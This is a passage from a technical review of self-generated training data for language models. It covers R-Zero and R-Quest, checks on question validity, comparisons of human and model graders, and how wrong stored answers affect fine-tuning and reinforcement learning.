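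The fifth-round figures suggest how strong this effect is. The 27.64% share equals 34 out of 123, which would fit if 123 of the 200 sampled questions had passed the filter. In that case, the filter kept 74% of the invalid questions and only 43% of the valid ones, and 58% of the questions it discarded were valid.

The Challenger's reward also encourages unclear questions, since it is easier to split the Solver's attempts with an unclear question than with a clear one of exactly the right difficulty. The filter does, however, remove defective questions with one obvious repair, such as the tank with the open drain, if the Solver repairs them the same way every time. The defective questions that remain have competing repairs, and the reference model may well choose a different one from the Solver. Part of the falling agreement in R-Zero's audits could therefore reflect defective questions rather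 than wrong answers to good ones.

### The repair experiment

To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contain the same 766 valid questions. The first also contains 507 invalid ones, and the second has versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol repaired, with instructions to stay in the same area of mathematics and change the difficulty as little as possible.

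Training on the two sets gave similar results at first, but they later diverged. The final average on seven mathematics benchmarks was 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the originals. The untrained model scored 46.17, so almost all the benefit of training had disappeared by the end when the invalid questions were left in.

The experiment is well matched, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unclear wording. The repaired set probably also had far more correct stored answers, since an invalid question can't have one. Some of the difference might also be luck, because it comes from comparing two training runs. Repairs can also fail. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o that a question was defective and asked for a corrected version, human graders accepted about 95% of its repairs to unrealistic questions, but only 53% for contradictions and 49% for missing conditions. GPT-5.6-Sol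 is much newer and presumably does better, and any failed repairs would have made the measured benefit smaller.

### R-Quest

R-Quest, the method that Li and colleagues built on these findings, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions before self-training begins. The solver trains on 1,943 questions from R-Zero's first five rounds, with verdicts and reviewed answers from GPT-5.6-Sol, and another 297 questions serve as a test. It learns to respond with either an answer or the word INVALID. A correct answer or a correct rejection scores 1, rejecting a valid question scores −0.5, and most other responses score 0.

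Self-training then proceeds much as in R-Zero, with two checks added. The solver first considers each new question nine times. If more than half of the responses are INVALID, the system discards the question and gives the question writer a negative reward. The solver then attempts each remaining question ten times to measure self-consistency, and the system still keeps only those with middling self-consistency.

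The other check is for repetition. A frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the question loses its reward if any of the eight is of the same type. If a fraction $p$ of the batch shares a question's type, that question passes with a probability of about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 10% and 6% when $p$ is 30%. In the fifth round, the five most common types made up 24% of R-Quest's training questions and 69% of R-Zero's. Doubling the number of comparisons reduced repetition further but also lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because it removed harder variants of familiar exercises.

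| System (Qwen3-4B-Base) | Best mathematics score in five rounds |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.17 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 |
| R-Quest without the validity check | 50.27 |
| R-Quest without the repetition check | 51.02 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 |

The advantage is modest over five rounds and much larger over ten. By the tenth round, R-Zero's score had dropped to 34.60, far below the untrained model's, while R-Quest's had reached its peak of 51.92. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds without its validity check, but without the repetition check it declined only mildly and stayed above the untrained model. On a second model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, R-Quest raised the score from 24.90 to 30.69 and R-Zero raised it to 28.25. R-Quest also did better on programming tests, although it had trained only on mathematics.

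R-Quest's stored answers were also more accurate. In the tenth round, 54.69% of its answers to valid questions that could be checked were correct, compared with 2.06% of R-Zero's majority answers. But nearly half of R-Quest's answers to these questions were still wrong, and checking whether a question is valid can't fix a wrong answer.

The solver became good at rejecting invalid questions, partly by rejecting too much. On the 297 test questions, the tenth-round solver caught 152 of the 176 invalid ones but accepted only 72 of the 121 valid ones. The reward may explain why. Suppose a question is invalid with probability $p$, and the solver would answer it correctly with probability $a$ if it were valid. Rejecting the question earns $p-\tfrac12(1-p)$ on average and answering it earns $(1-p)a$, so rejection pays when

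$$p > \frac{2a+1}{2a+3}.$$

This threshold is only one third for a question that the solver cannot answer. In the initial training set, 59% of the questions are invalid, so a solver that couldn't tell valid questions from invalid ones would do best to reject everything, unless it could solve more than about 92% of the valid ones. A rule that favours rejection keeps invalid questions out, but it also discards hard valid questions that the solver could have learned from.

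### Who judged validity

Nearly all of these validity figures depend on one strong model's judgement. People looked at questions in the labelled set only when an automatic review flagged them. One of the six categories was for questions that GPT-5.6-Sol couldn't judge reliably, and these counted as invalid. If later questions were harder to judge, some of the decline from 76.5% to 39.5% would reflect the model's uncertainty.

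The comparison between R-Zero and R-Quest has a related weakness. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the labels used to train R-Quest's solver to recognise defects, and it later judged the validity of R-Quest's questions. If it regularly misses some kind of defect, the solver will probably learn to miss it too, and the final check won't catch it. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the method works, because they don't depend on GPT-5.6-Sol's judgments of validity. But R-Quest had an advantage there too, since R-Zero received no labels from a stronger model.

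The judges in ValiMath differed by 16 points on how many questions were valid, so R-Zero's exact figure of 39.5% is uncertain. The decline is more convincing than the figure itself, provided that the judge didn't become much stricter or less reliable as the questions changed. Testing such a judge on questions that people have deliberately made unanswerable can show how far to trust it.

### Checking validity separately

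An auditor can first ask the reference model whether each question is valid, then compute agreement only on the questions it labels valid. Suppose it labels 150 of 200 sampled questions valid and matches the stored answer on 120 of those. The auditor can then report that 75% of the questions appear valid and that agreement on these is 80%. A single agreement rate for all 200 questions would also count any matches on the 50 rejected questions.

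A validity check can also be part of how a system generates tasks. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, start from the same flaw in systems like R-Zero, which is that a question writer can earn rewards for difficulty by producing broken questions. In their system, the writer has to supply both a problem $x$ and a reference solution $y^*$, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects the pair. The writer's reward is

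$$R = \mathbb{1}[V(x,y^*)=1]\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Acc}(x,y^*)\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the verifier's verdict and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. If the verifier rejects the pair, the solver's failures earn nothing. The verdict covers the question and its answer together, so the check comes before difficulty, though it isn't a separate check of the question alone.

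For indefinite integrals, the verifier can be a program instead of a language model. It differentiates the proposed answer and checks that the result equals the function in the question. With this check, the share of valid pairs rose from 30.6% to 65.2% in the first 50 training steps. The valid problems became slightly easier during those steps, then harder. By step 200, 75.5% of the pairs were valid, and the solver's success rate on those had fallen from 42.0% to 17.6%. After three rounds, the solver was right on 51.0% of competition-level integrals, up from 28.8%. R-Zero's best result on the same test was 31.9%.

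General mathematics has no such program, so Lai and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 as the verifier while training the question writer, and used GPT-5.4 to check the solver's training problems. The solver's overall score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, compared with 66.2% for R-Zero and 67.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is small, and it is unclear how much a better verifier could add. An independent verifier has a clear advantage over majority voting when the solver gets a valid problem wrong on every attempt. The verifier can still accept the problem, whereas majority voting could only store a wrong answer or drop the problem.

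Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, check questions without any outside model. Their model writes a question with a solution and an answer, then solves the question again in a fresh context, without access to the original solution. It also rewrites the question in different words and solves that version. The system keeps the question only if both attempts give the original answer. The paraphrase is meant to catch ambiguous questions, whose answers may change when the wording favours another reading.

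The researchers tried the filters on a small Gemma model and measured its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model scored 37.5% before training and 42.7% after training on unfiltered questions. Filtering the questions with both tests raised this to 45.4%, but the experiment doesn't show how much the paraphrase contributed. Also dropping questions that the model always answered with the stored answer raised the score to 47.7%.

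A paraphrase check works best on defects that depend on wording. Asking how many whole numbers lie "from 5 to 10" instead of "between 5 and 10" could easily change the answer from 4 to 6. But a model that ignores the open drain in one version of the tank question will probably ignore it in another. Similarly, 64 divided by 32.5 is the same in any wording. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure self-consistency rather than correctness, and that consistent errors still get into the training data.

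## Comparisons with human grading

Most of the evidence on R-Zero's questions comes from one model's verdicts. Other projects had people grade samples of generated tasks, and a few also recorded a model's verdicts on the same tasks. These comparisons give some idea of when a model's verdict can replace a person's, although people make mistakes too.

### Samples graded by the researchers

In *Self-Instruct* (Wang et al., 2022), GPT-3 wrote the tasks. A much stronger model wasn't readily available to check them, so one of the researchers graded 200 of them. Each task had an instruction and a stored answer, and many also had an input, such as a paragraph to summarise. Scores varied widely between these parts.

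| Part graded | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The instruction describes a valid task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The stored answer is correct and acceptable | 58% |
| All parts pass | 54% |

Of these tasks, 92% had a valid instruction, but only 54% (±6.9 points) also had a suitable input and a correct stored answer. The faults tended to occur together, since only 42% of the tasks would have passed all three checks if the faults were unrelated (0.92 × 0.79 × 0.58). At most 79% of the tasks had both a valid instruction and a suitable input, so the stored answer was correct for at least 68% of those tasks (0.54 / 0.79).

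Honovich, Scialom and colleagues published *Unnatural Instructions* in the same year and also graded 200 examples, finding 113 (56.5%) correct. Of the others, 9 had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that didn't fit the instruction, and 43 had a wrong output. Leaving out the 44 examples with a bad instruction or input, 113 of 156 answers (72%) were correct. This figure is more useful than the 56.5% for comparison with an agreement rate, because it doesn't count bad questions as wrong answers.

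In *Ensemble-Instruct*, Lee, Sultan and colleagues (2023) generated tasks with smaller open models and filtered them by agreement. Two further models answered each task, and a program compared the wording of the three outputs. It dropped the task if any two outputs had almost no wording in common, and otherwise stored one of the two most similar outputs. One of the researchers then graded 140 of the remaining tasks.

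| Grade | No separate input | With an input |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 77 | 22 |
| Doubtful | 9 | 3 |
| Bad | 14 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** |

77% of the tasks without an input were good, compared with 55% of those with one. The second figure has a margin of error of 15 points, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Tasks with an input were probably worse because the generator had to write an extra part and make it fit the instruction.

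The paper's overall score of 70.7% depends on the mix of tasks in the sample. The project's data sets were split almost evenly between the two types of task, and an even split in the sample would lower the score to 66%. Counting the doubtful tasks as good would raise the 66% to about 74%.

We can't conclude that generated tasks improved from 54% good in 2022 to 71% good in 2023, because different people graded them using different categories, and the later tasks had already passed an agreement filter. These scores are also weak evidence about current generators.

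### Checking only what a model has passed

*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models turn existing mathematics problems into harder ones. The model writes a new problem and its solution, running code to try out ideas, and a checker based on the same model looks for flaws in both. The checkers accepted 477 problems written by five different models. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, passed 432 of them, or 90.6%.

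A mathematics postgraduate on the research team checked 127 distinct problems that GPT-5.2 had passed and confirmed 126 of them. The Wilson interval runs from about 96% to almost 100%, so very few of the problems GPT-5.2 passed were bad. However, checking only passed problems can't show how many good ones GPT-5.2 rejected. The table gives an invented example in which two judges assess the same 200 problems, 150 of which are valid.

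| Outcome | Accurate judge | Overly strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid problems passed | 148 | 74 |
| Invalid problems passed | 2 | 1 |
| Valid problems rejected | 2 | 76 |
| Invalid problems rejected | 48 | 49 |
| **Passed problems that a perfect grader would confirm** | **98.7%** | **98.7%** |
| **Judge's estimate of the valid share** | **75%** | **37.5%** |

People who checked only the passed problems would rate the two judges equally, even though the second, stricter judge's estimate of the share of valid problems is only half the true figure. The stricter judge may be acceptable for a team that only wants clean training data, since it just discards some good problems, but it is useless for an auditor who wants to know how many problems are valid.

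Between about 90% and 99% of the 477 problems in *Code2Math* were valid, depending on how many of the 45 that GPT-5.2 rejected were actually valid. The checkers had probably already discarded some good problems, because they rejected any problem whose proposed solution had a flaw, even if the problem was sound. When Kimi-K2 wrote the problems, its checker rejected an average of 5.7 attempts on these grounds for every problem that succeeded.

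The human check of solvers' answers had a better design. Guo, Xie and colleagues took 1,226 answers, half of which GPT-5.2 had marked correct and half incorrect. The human grader agreed with 1,134 of the marks, or 92.5%. Chance agreement in a balanced sample is exactly 50%, so Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, is 0.85, which is high. But the total doesn't show how many of the 92 disagreements were over answers GPT-5.2 had accepted. The share of accepted answers that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from zero, if GPT-5.2 had rejected all 92, to 15%, if it had accepted them all.

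In another part of the audit, GPT-5.2 and the human graders each judged that 34 of 35 problems based on olympiad questions had become harder in a worthwhile way. Their verdicts matched on only 33 problems because each failed a different one. Kappa is −0.03, because two graders who each failed one problem at random would match about as often. A sample with so few failures can't show whether the model recognises the problems that people would fail.

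### Preferences and other judgement calls

Agreement is weaker when graders assess a question's style or appeal. In *MCQG-SRefine*, Yao, Parashar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn patients' case histories into questions for the US medical licensing exam, then criticise and rewrite its own questions. Two medical students compared each rewritten question with one that GPT-4 had produced without this step, and chose the better one without knowing which was which. They agreed on 87.5% of the pairs (kappa 0.67). A physician then helped them reach a final verdict on each pair.

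GPT-4 compared the same pairs twice, with the two questions in opposite orders, and its choice depended on the order for 35% of them. On the rest, it agreed with the experts' verdict 61.5% of the time. The chance-corrected figure was 0.21, labelled Cohen's kappa in the paper's text but Kendall's tau (a measure of rank correlation) in a table. Agreement was poor by either measure, but the sample was also tiny. The published percentages fit 40 pairs, with consistent choices on 26 and matches on 16 of those, which gives the 61.5% a margin of error of about 19 points. Claude 3 Opus matched the experts on 68% of the pairs where its choice was consistent, but there were only 19 such pairs.

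Yao and colleagues got better results when GPT-4 scored the questions on separate criteria, such as clarity and relevance. With all 30 criteria, its preferences matched the experts' on 67.5% of the pairs. They then tried every combination of the most promising criteria, and the best one raised agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.54. This improvement is probably overstated, because they used the same expert verdicts to choose the combination and to measure its agreement. With thousands of combinations and so few pairs, some combination would agree well with the experts by chance.

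The experts' and GPT-4's preferences were more similar on average than on individual pairs. The experts preferred the rewritten question in 72.5% of the pairs, and GPT-4 preferred it about 80% of the time across a much larger set. A model may therefore be good enough to compare two ways of generating questions, even if it can't reliably identify individual bad questions.

None of these preferences measure answer accuracy. The experts also checked for factual errors and found them in 3 of GPT-4's 40 direct questions (7.5%) and 2 of the 40 rewritten ones (5%).

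Results were similarly mixed for school problems. Ikram, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, had GPT-5.2 rewrite homework problems around pupils' interests, such as basketball or video games. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each problem was realistic, easy enough to read, and authentic, meaning that pupils could relate to it. Three people with college-level mathematics graded 45 of the problems by the same rules. This sample included problems that GPT-5.2 had judged to fail, unlike the sample in *Code2Math*'s validity check. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a version of kappa for more than two graders.

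| Criterion | Agreement among the three people (Fleiss' kappa) | Model matches human majority | Kappa between model and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.31 | 66.7% | 0.32 |
| Readability | 0.10 | 80.0% | 0.28 |
| Authenticity | 0.02 | 51.1% | 0.13 |

The model looks worst on authenticity, where it matched the majority about as often as chance. But the three human graders barely agreed with one another on authenticity, so their majority verdict is a poor standard for judging the model. The 80% agreement on readability is less impressive than it looks, since most problems passed and a judge could score well by passing everything. The researchers left out solvability because there were too few failures for a meaningful result.

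In at least one case, the model seems to have been right and the human graders wrong. A problem described a player who throws "7.1 innings in one game and 3.4 innings in another". An inning has three outs, so baseball counts partial innings in thirds, not tenths. The model rejected the problem as unrealistic, while the human graders passed it, probably because they didn't know the rule. A comparison that treats the human majority as correct counts this as an error by the model.

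### Finding faulty questions

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found thousands of questions about images that a small model answered correctly and a larger model from the same family got wrong. Some of these questions might have had bad answer keys, so the researchers had to separate faulty questions from real mistakes. The questions came from benchmarks, but an auditor of generated tasks faces the same difficulty when a stored answer and a reference answer differ.

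GPT-5.4 examined 1,300 of the questions and flagged 2.6% as faulty or ambiguous, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 10.5%. Three of the researchers labelled 127 questions and flagged 20 of them (15.7%) by majority vote. The human and model percentages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers deliberately chose extra questions that at least one of the models had flagged. The human rate for all 1,300 would probably be lower than 15.7%, so these figures are only weak evidence that people notice more faults than models do.

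Comparing verdicts on the same 127 questions avoids this problem. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 88.2% of them and Claude on 84.3%. The majority accepted 107 of the questions, so a judge that never flagged anything would also have scored 84.3%. GPT-5.4 beat that judge by five questions, and Claude equalled it. The human graders were more consistent with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, although one flagged 17 questions, another 22 and the third 26.

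The instructions may explain part of the gap. The prompt showed each judge the answer key, labelled the larger model's response as incorrect and asked why that model had failed. It also told the judge to call a question faulty only on strong evidence. These instructions encourage a judge to side with the key, a bias that a reference model doesn't have when it answers without seeing the key.

Many of the questions people flagged came from benchmarks with known labelling errors or debatable answers. On visual reasoning tests, people and models agreed that almost all failures were real mistakes. Tasks with clear-cut answers may therefore produce fewer disputes than these overall rates suggest.

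### Judges that cannot answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared judge models' verdicts on 1,200 model responses with people's labels of correct or incorrect. The judges agreed with people less often on questions the judges couldn't answer correctly themselves. A high overall agreement rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions and agrees with people on 95% of the responses to those, but on only 60% of the responses to the rest. Its overall agreement is 88%, even though it does only slightly better than chance on the questions where help is most needed.

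Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person improved its verdicts. When given good answers to consult, the small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given answers written by a model. This helps little in auditing generated tasks, because the stored answer is what is in doubt. A judge given a wrong stored answer might well reject correct responses.

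*RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used models to extract 14,056 research-level problems from the mathematical literature and rewrite them to be self-contained. About 59% of the problems were listed as open. Two models judged a sample of attempted solutions and found 3.7% and 4.3% of them correct, but they differed much more on how many were partly correct, at 7.1% and 18.6%. The similar rates of correct solutions don't show that the judges were right, because most of the problems have no known solution to check against.

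### How reliable are the human graders?

In *Self-Instruct*, *Ensemble-Instruct*, *Code2Math* and the study of image questions, members of the research teams did the grading. They knew the material well but had an interest in the result. When only one person grades, there is no way to tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

Son and colleagues instead hired four doctoral students in mathematics who had no part in building the data set. They gave each student about 1,000 problems and asked them to choose familiar ones to review. This makes sense for research mathematics but may have favoured problems that were easy to understand. A specialist in number theory and arithmetic geometry wrote 99 of the 138 reviews, although number theory accounts for only 5.7% of the problems.

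The students rated how well each problem could be understood without its source. In 83.3% of the reviews, the problem got the top rating on all five criteria, and in 2.9% it got the lowest rating on at least one. Five reviews reported a definite defect, such as an instruction that said only "or disprove" instead of "prove or disprove". In a separate check of 500 random problems, GPT-5.5 judged 94.2% to be self-contained. That is between the strict human figure of 83.3% and the lenient figure of 97.1%, which counts every review with no lowest rating. The two checks are broadly consistent, but they used different samples, and neither tested whether the problems could be solved.

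Experts can also disagree about whether a question has an answer, so a single expert's verdict on this is far from certain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, a 2025 paper, reports a kappa of 0.519 between experts who checked questions that were meant to be unanswerable. If half the questions really had no answer and the experts made mistakes independently and equally often, each expert was wrong about 14% of the time. If nearly all the questions were unanswerable, fewer mistakes would produce the same kappa.

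Human grading errors limit what a graded sample can show, just as a reference model's errors do. The grader of *Self-Instruct* marked 58% of the stored answers in the sample correct. If the grader was wrong about 5% of the tasks, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 53% to 63%, before allowing for sampling error.

As models improve, when a model's answer differs from the human solution, the error is more often in the human solution. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics with well-defined answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the model had found errors in those solutions. If four such answers had stayed marked wrong, for example, its score would have been 90% instead of 98%.

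This matters for audits because a strong reference model makes few mistakes, so errors in the human answers can account for a large share of the mismatches. The physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues re-examined also had some faulty answer keys. In both cases, people found the errors by rechecking the disputed answers instead of assuming that the human key was right.

### What grading costs

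Son and colleagues paid $26 per review, or $3,588 for all 138. At that price, reviewing every problem in their data set once would cost about $365,000. The reviewers only had to judge whether each problem was clearly stated. Solving it would have taken far longer, if it was possible at all.

GPT-6 Astra's answers in *TheoPhysEval* cost less than $3 each on average, for calculations that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. At that price, an auditor would pay less than $600 for answers to a sample of 200 tasks, compared with $5,200 for human reviews at $26 each. The comparison is rough because answering a task and reviewing one are different jobs, but it probably understates the advantage of using a model, since answering is harder.

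Model answers are cheap enough to collect for every sampled task, so people can spend their time on the disputed ones. But people also need to check some of the tasks on which the answers match, since both answers can contain the same error.

### Where the verdicts match and where they part

People and models agree best on whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, as the kappa of 0.85 in *Code2Math* suggests. This supports using model judges to audit mathematical tasks, provided that the questions are valid and the judge is strong enough to solve them. People and models agree less reliably on whether a question is faulty. Rahman and colleagues' human checkers overturned 43% of GPT-4's verdicts that problems were unsolvable, and in the image study, GPT-5.4 barely beat a judge that accepted everything. Agreement is weakest on preferences and authenticity, but the human verdicts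 on these may reflect little more than one person's taste.

When human and model verdicts differ, either can be wrong. GPT-4 called solvable problems unsolvable, but the baseball graders missed an unrealistic number, and the physicists' solutions contained errors. Counting every disagreement as a model error would therefore make a good model look worse than it is, especially on hard questions. A fairer test would have another expert review the disputed cases without knowing which verdict came from the model.

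## Whether agreement predicts useful training data

Correct answers matter to a training team only if they produce a better model. The direct way to test whether filtering by agreement helps is to train two copies of the same model, one on tasks filtered by agreement and one on an equally large unfiltered sample from the same pool, and compare them.

### Filtering one pool of answers

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for supervised fine-tuning in *OpenThoughts*. For each subject, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 worked answers, and each filter supplied 31,600 of them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. One filter kept answers that agreed with the majority of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at the same question, and another kept answers that a GPT model approved. The table gives the trained models' average scores on eight benchmarks.

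| Answers kept | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Majority answers | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Approved by a GPT model | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

The random half is the fair baseline because it is the same size as the filtered sets. The majority filter scored 1.5 points higher than the random half on code, but 0.6 lower on mathematics and 0.8 lower on science. The scores have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, so the code gain is probably real and the two losses could be noise. Keeping all the data scored higher than either filter in all three subjects, and Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe.

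Wrong answers could still be harmful. DeepSeek-R1 may have made too few mistakes for a filter to matter much. In fine-tuning, the model also learns to imitate thousands of words of reasoning, so it can still learn correct steps from a solution that goes wrong only in the last line.

Filtering an earlier version of the data set had mixed results. The filter dropped solutions that failed answer matching or unit tests, which are small programs that check code. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.9 with the filter and 45.0 without it, while a 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.5 with it and 62.1 without. The unfiltered set was presumably larger, which could explain the smaller model's result but not the larger model's.

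How answers were matched made a surprisingly large difference. When a language model did the matching, the filter kept 114,000 examples, and a model trained on them scored 44.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. A rule-based checker kept 83,000, and the model trained on those scored 22.7% under the same scoring. Losing about a quarter of the data seems unlikely to halve the score by itself, so the checker may have removed many of the most useful examples. Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers that are complicated.

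### The verification ceiling

For programming tasks, unit tests often replace the stored answer. If a model wrote the tests, a pass means only that the program does what that model judged correct. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call the resulting limit the "verification ceiling" in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. Correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject are left out of the training data.

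The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 generated examples and a fixed set of public ones, with three training runs per setting. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the share of benchmark problems solved at the first attempt by 3 points, but requiring three or four tests lowered it again. The stricter requirements made the training set cleaner but also easier, because they removed hard problems disproportionately.

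Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring a perfect score, but the benefit depended on how thorough the tests were. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% raised the score by about a point when the tests were thorough and lowered it by half a point when they were basic. These differences are small, but their direction makes sense, because a program that fails one of many hard tests is probably nearly right, while one that fails a basic test may not work at all.

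Gureja and colleagues also had programmers review 300 generated programs and write their own tests. Of the programs that had failed the model's basic tests, 49% passed the tests written by junior programmers. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. Most of the model's tests were correct but missed some cases, so they also let faulty programs through.

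Correctness still helped when the researchers isolated it. For each of 41,000 problems, they took one solution that passed most of its tests (85% on average) and one that passed very few (5%). Training on the better solutions gave scores 3 points higher than training on the worse ones. Because both sets contained the same problems, this is good evidence that correct solutions make better training data. However, the gain is modest for such a large difference in pass rates.

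### Difficulty as a confounder

Choosing harder problems gave a bigger gain than choosing correct solutions. Gureja and colleagues compared a training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems with one where the shares were reversed. Training on the harder set gave scores 6 points higher, although its solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

Guha and colleagues found something similar, but the gain depended on how they measured difficulty. Selecting the code questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest raised the average score from 39.7 with random selection to 43.0. For mathematics, the same kind of rating made almost no difference, but selecting the questions to which a model wrote the longest responses raised the score from 35.2 to 41.9, a much larger gain than any answer filter gave.

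An agreement filter has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the reference model gets every easy task right but only 60% of the hard ones. Keeping only the tasks with matching answers changes the set as follows.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 50 | 47 |
| Hard tasks | 50 | 16 |
| Correct stored answers | 72% | 98% |
| Share of hard tasks | 50% | 25% |

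The filter removes nearly all the wrong answers, but it also discards 10 of the 25 hard tasks that had correct answers, because the reference model got them wrong. If a model trained on the filtered set does no better than one trained on a random set, either correct answers don't matter or the loss of hard tasks cancelled out their benefit. The scores in *OpenThoughts* can't distinguish between these explanations.

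Comparing different answers to the same questions avoids most of the problem, as in the comparison of passing and failing programs. That comparison still leaves out the hardest questions, because it includes only those for which the teacher model produced at least one good solution. The experiment that repaired R-Zero's invalid questions came close to this design, since the repairs were meant to preserve each question's topic and difficulty. Another option is to sample the unfiltered set to match the filtered set's mix of difficulties, though the model rating difficulty can easily rate a defective question as hard.

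Harder questions can also make low agreement look useful. If a generator's questions get harder each round, agreement will probably fall, but the questions may still teach the learner something new. This may partly explain why R-Zero's models peaked at such different agreement rates.

### Good solvers and good teachers

AgoraBench, a 2024 benchmark of models as data generators, used six models to generate data and trained 99 student models on it. A generator's ability to solve problems did not reliably predict how much its students improved. A combination of measurements of the data itself predicted improvement better. These included response quality, instruction difficulty and perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model.

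Guha and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 with newer models. Students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics answers scored 44.2, compared with 41.6 for those trained on DeepSeek-R1's. QwQ-32B was also the better teacher for code and science, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher on several of the benchmarks. Solving ability was not all that mattered, and an agreement rate would not capture the other factors. For example, two teachers could have the same agreement rate because their final answers were identical, even if one explained its reasoning far better.

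### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning counts only the final answer, so errors in the stored answers should do more damage there than in fine-tuning. Experiments that add errors on purpose have produced different estimates of the damage, mainly because they add different kinds of error.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. With probability $p$, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of attempts, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. Reversing the results reverses the sign of every attempt's advantage $\hat A_i$, the quantity that tells training whether to make the attempt more or less likely. On average, the learner therefore receives

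$$(1-p)\hat A_i + p(-\hat A_i) = (1-2p)\hat A_i.$$

With $p$ at 20%, the average signal is 60% as strong but still in the right direction. In the experiment, the average score at that level was within one point of the score from training without errors, although the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score dropped substantially at 40%. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups, even at 10%, but most of those comparisons had only one or two training runs.

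These errors were also temporary, because the researchers redrew them at random each time a problem came up in training. A problem with reversed results on one pass would usually have correct results on the next, whereas a wrong stored answer is wrong on every pass.

Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, without reward errors and 72% with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

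Errors are more worrying when they come from the learner itself. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the stored answers, and it still improved a great deal. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the answer matching had failed. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data and trained again on 12,769 problems whose stored answers were actually wrong.

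The resulting model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With only 10% wrong answers, the average score was 1.5 points lower, and the gap grew steadily as that share increased. Algorithms designed to tolerate errors didn't close the gap.

Zhu and Kang found that human mistakes could be just as harmful. They corrected 372 of 600 tasks from a popular data set for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the original tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. The questions largely stayed the same in this comparison too, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

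### Which stored errors do harm

A simple calculation helps reconcile these results. Let $f^+$ be the share of wrong attempts that get a reward and $f^-$ the share of correct attempts that don't. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in terms of

$$J = 1 - f^+ - f^-.$$

If $J$ is positive, errors slow learning but don't change its direction. If $J$ is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, they favour wrong attempts. Experiments on programming tasks broadly matched this prediction, but at the same $J$, rewarding wrong attempts did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

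On a question with a wrong stored answer, every correct attempt goes unrewarded, so $f^-$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-f^+$. If the learner never gives the stored answer, all its attempts score zero and it learns nothing from the question. The question harms training when some attempts match the stored answer, which almost always happens if that answer is a pseudo-label. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the learner's average reward was 149% higher with its own wrong answers than with correct ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes.

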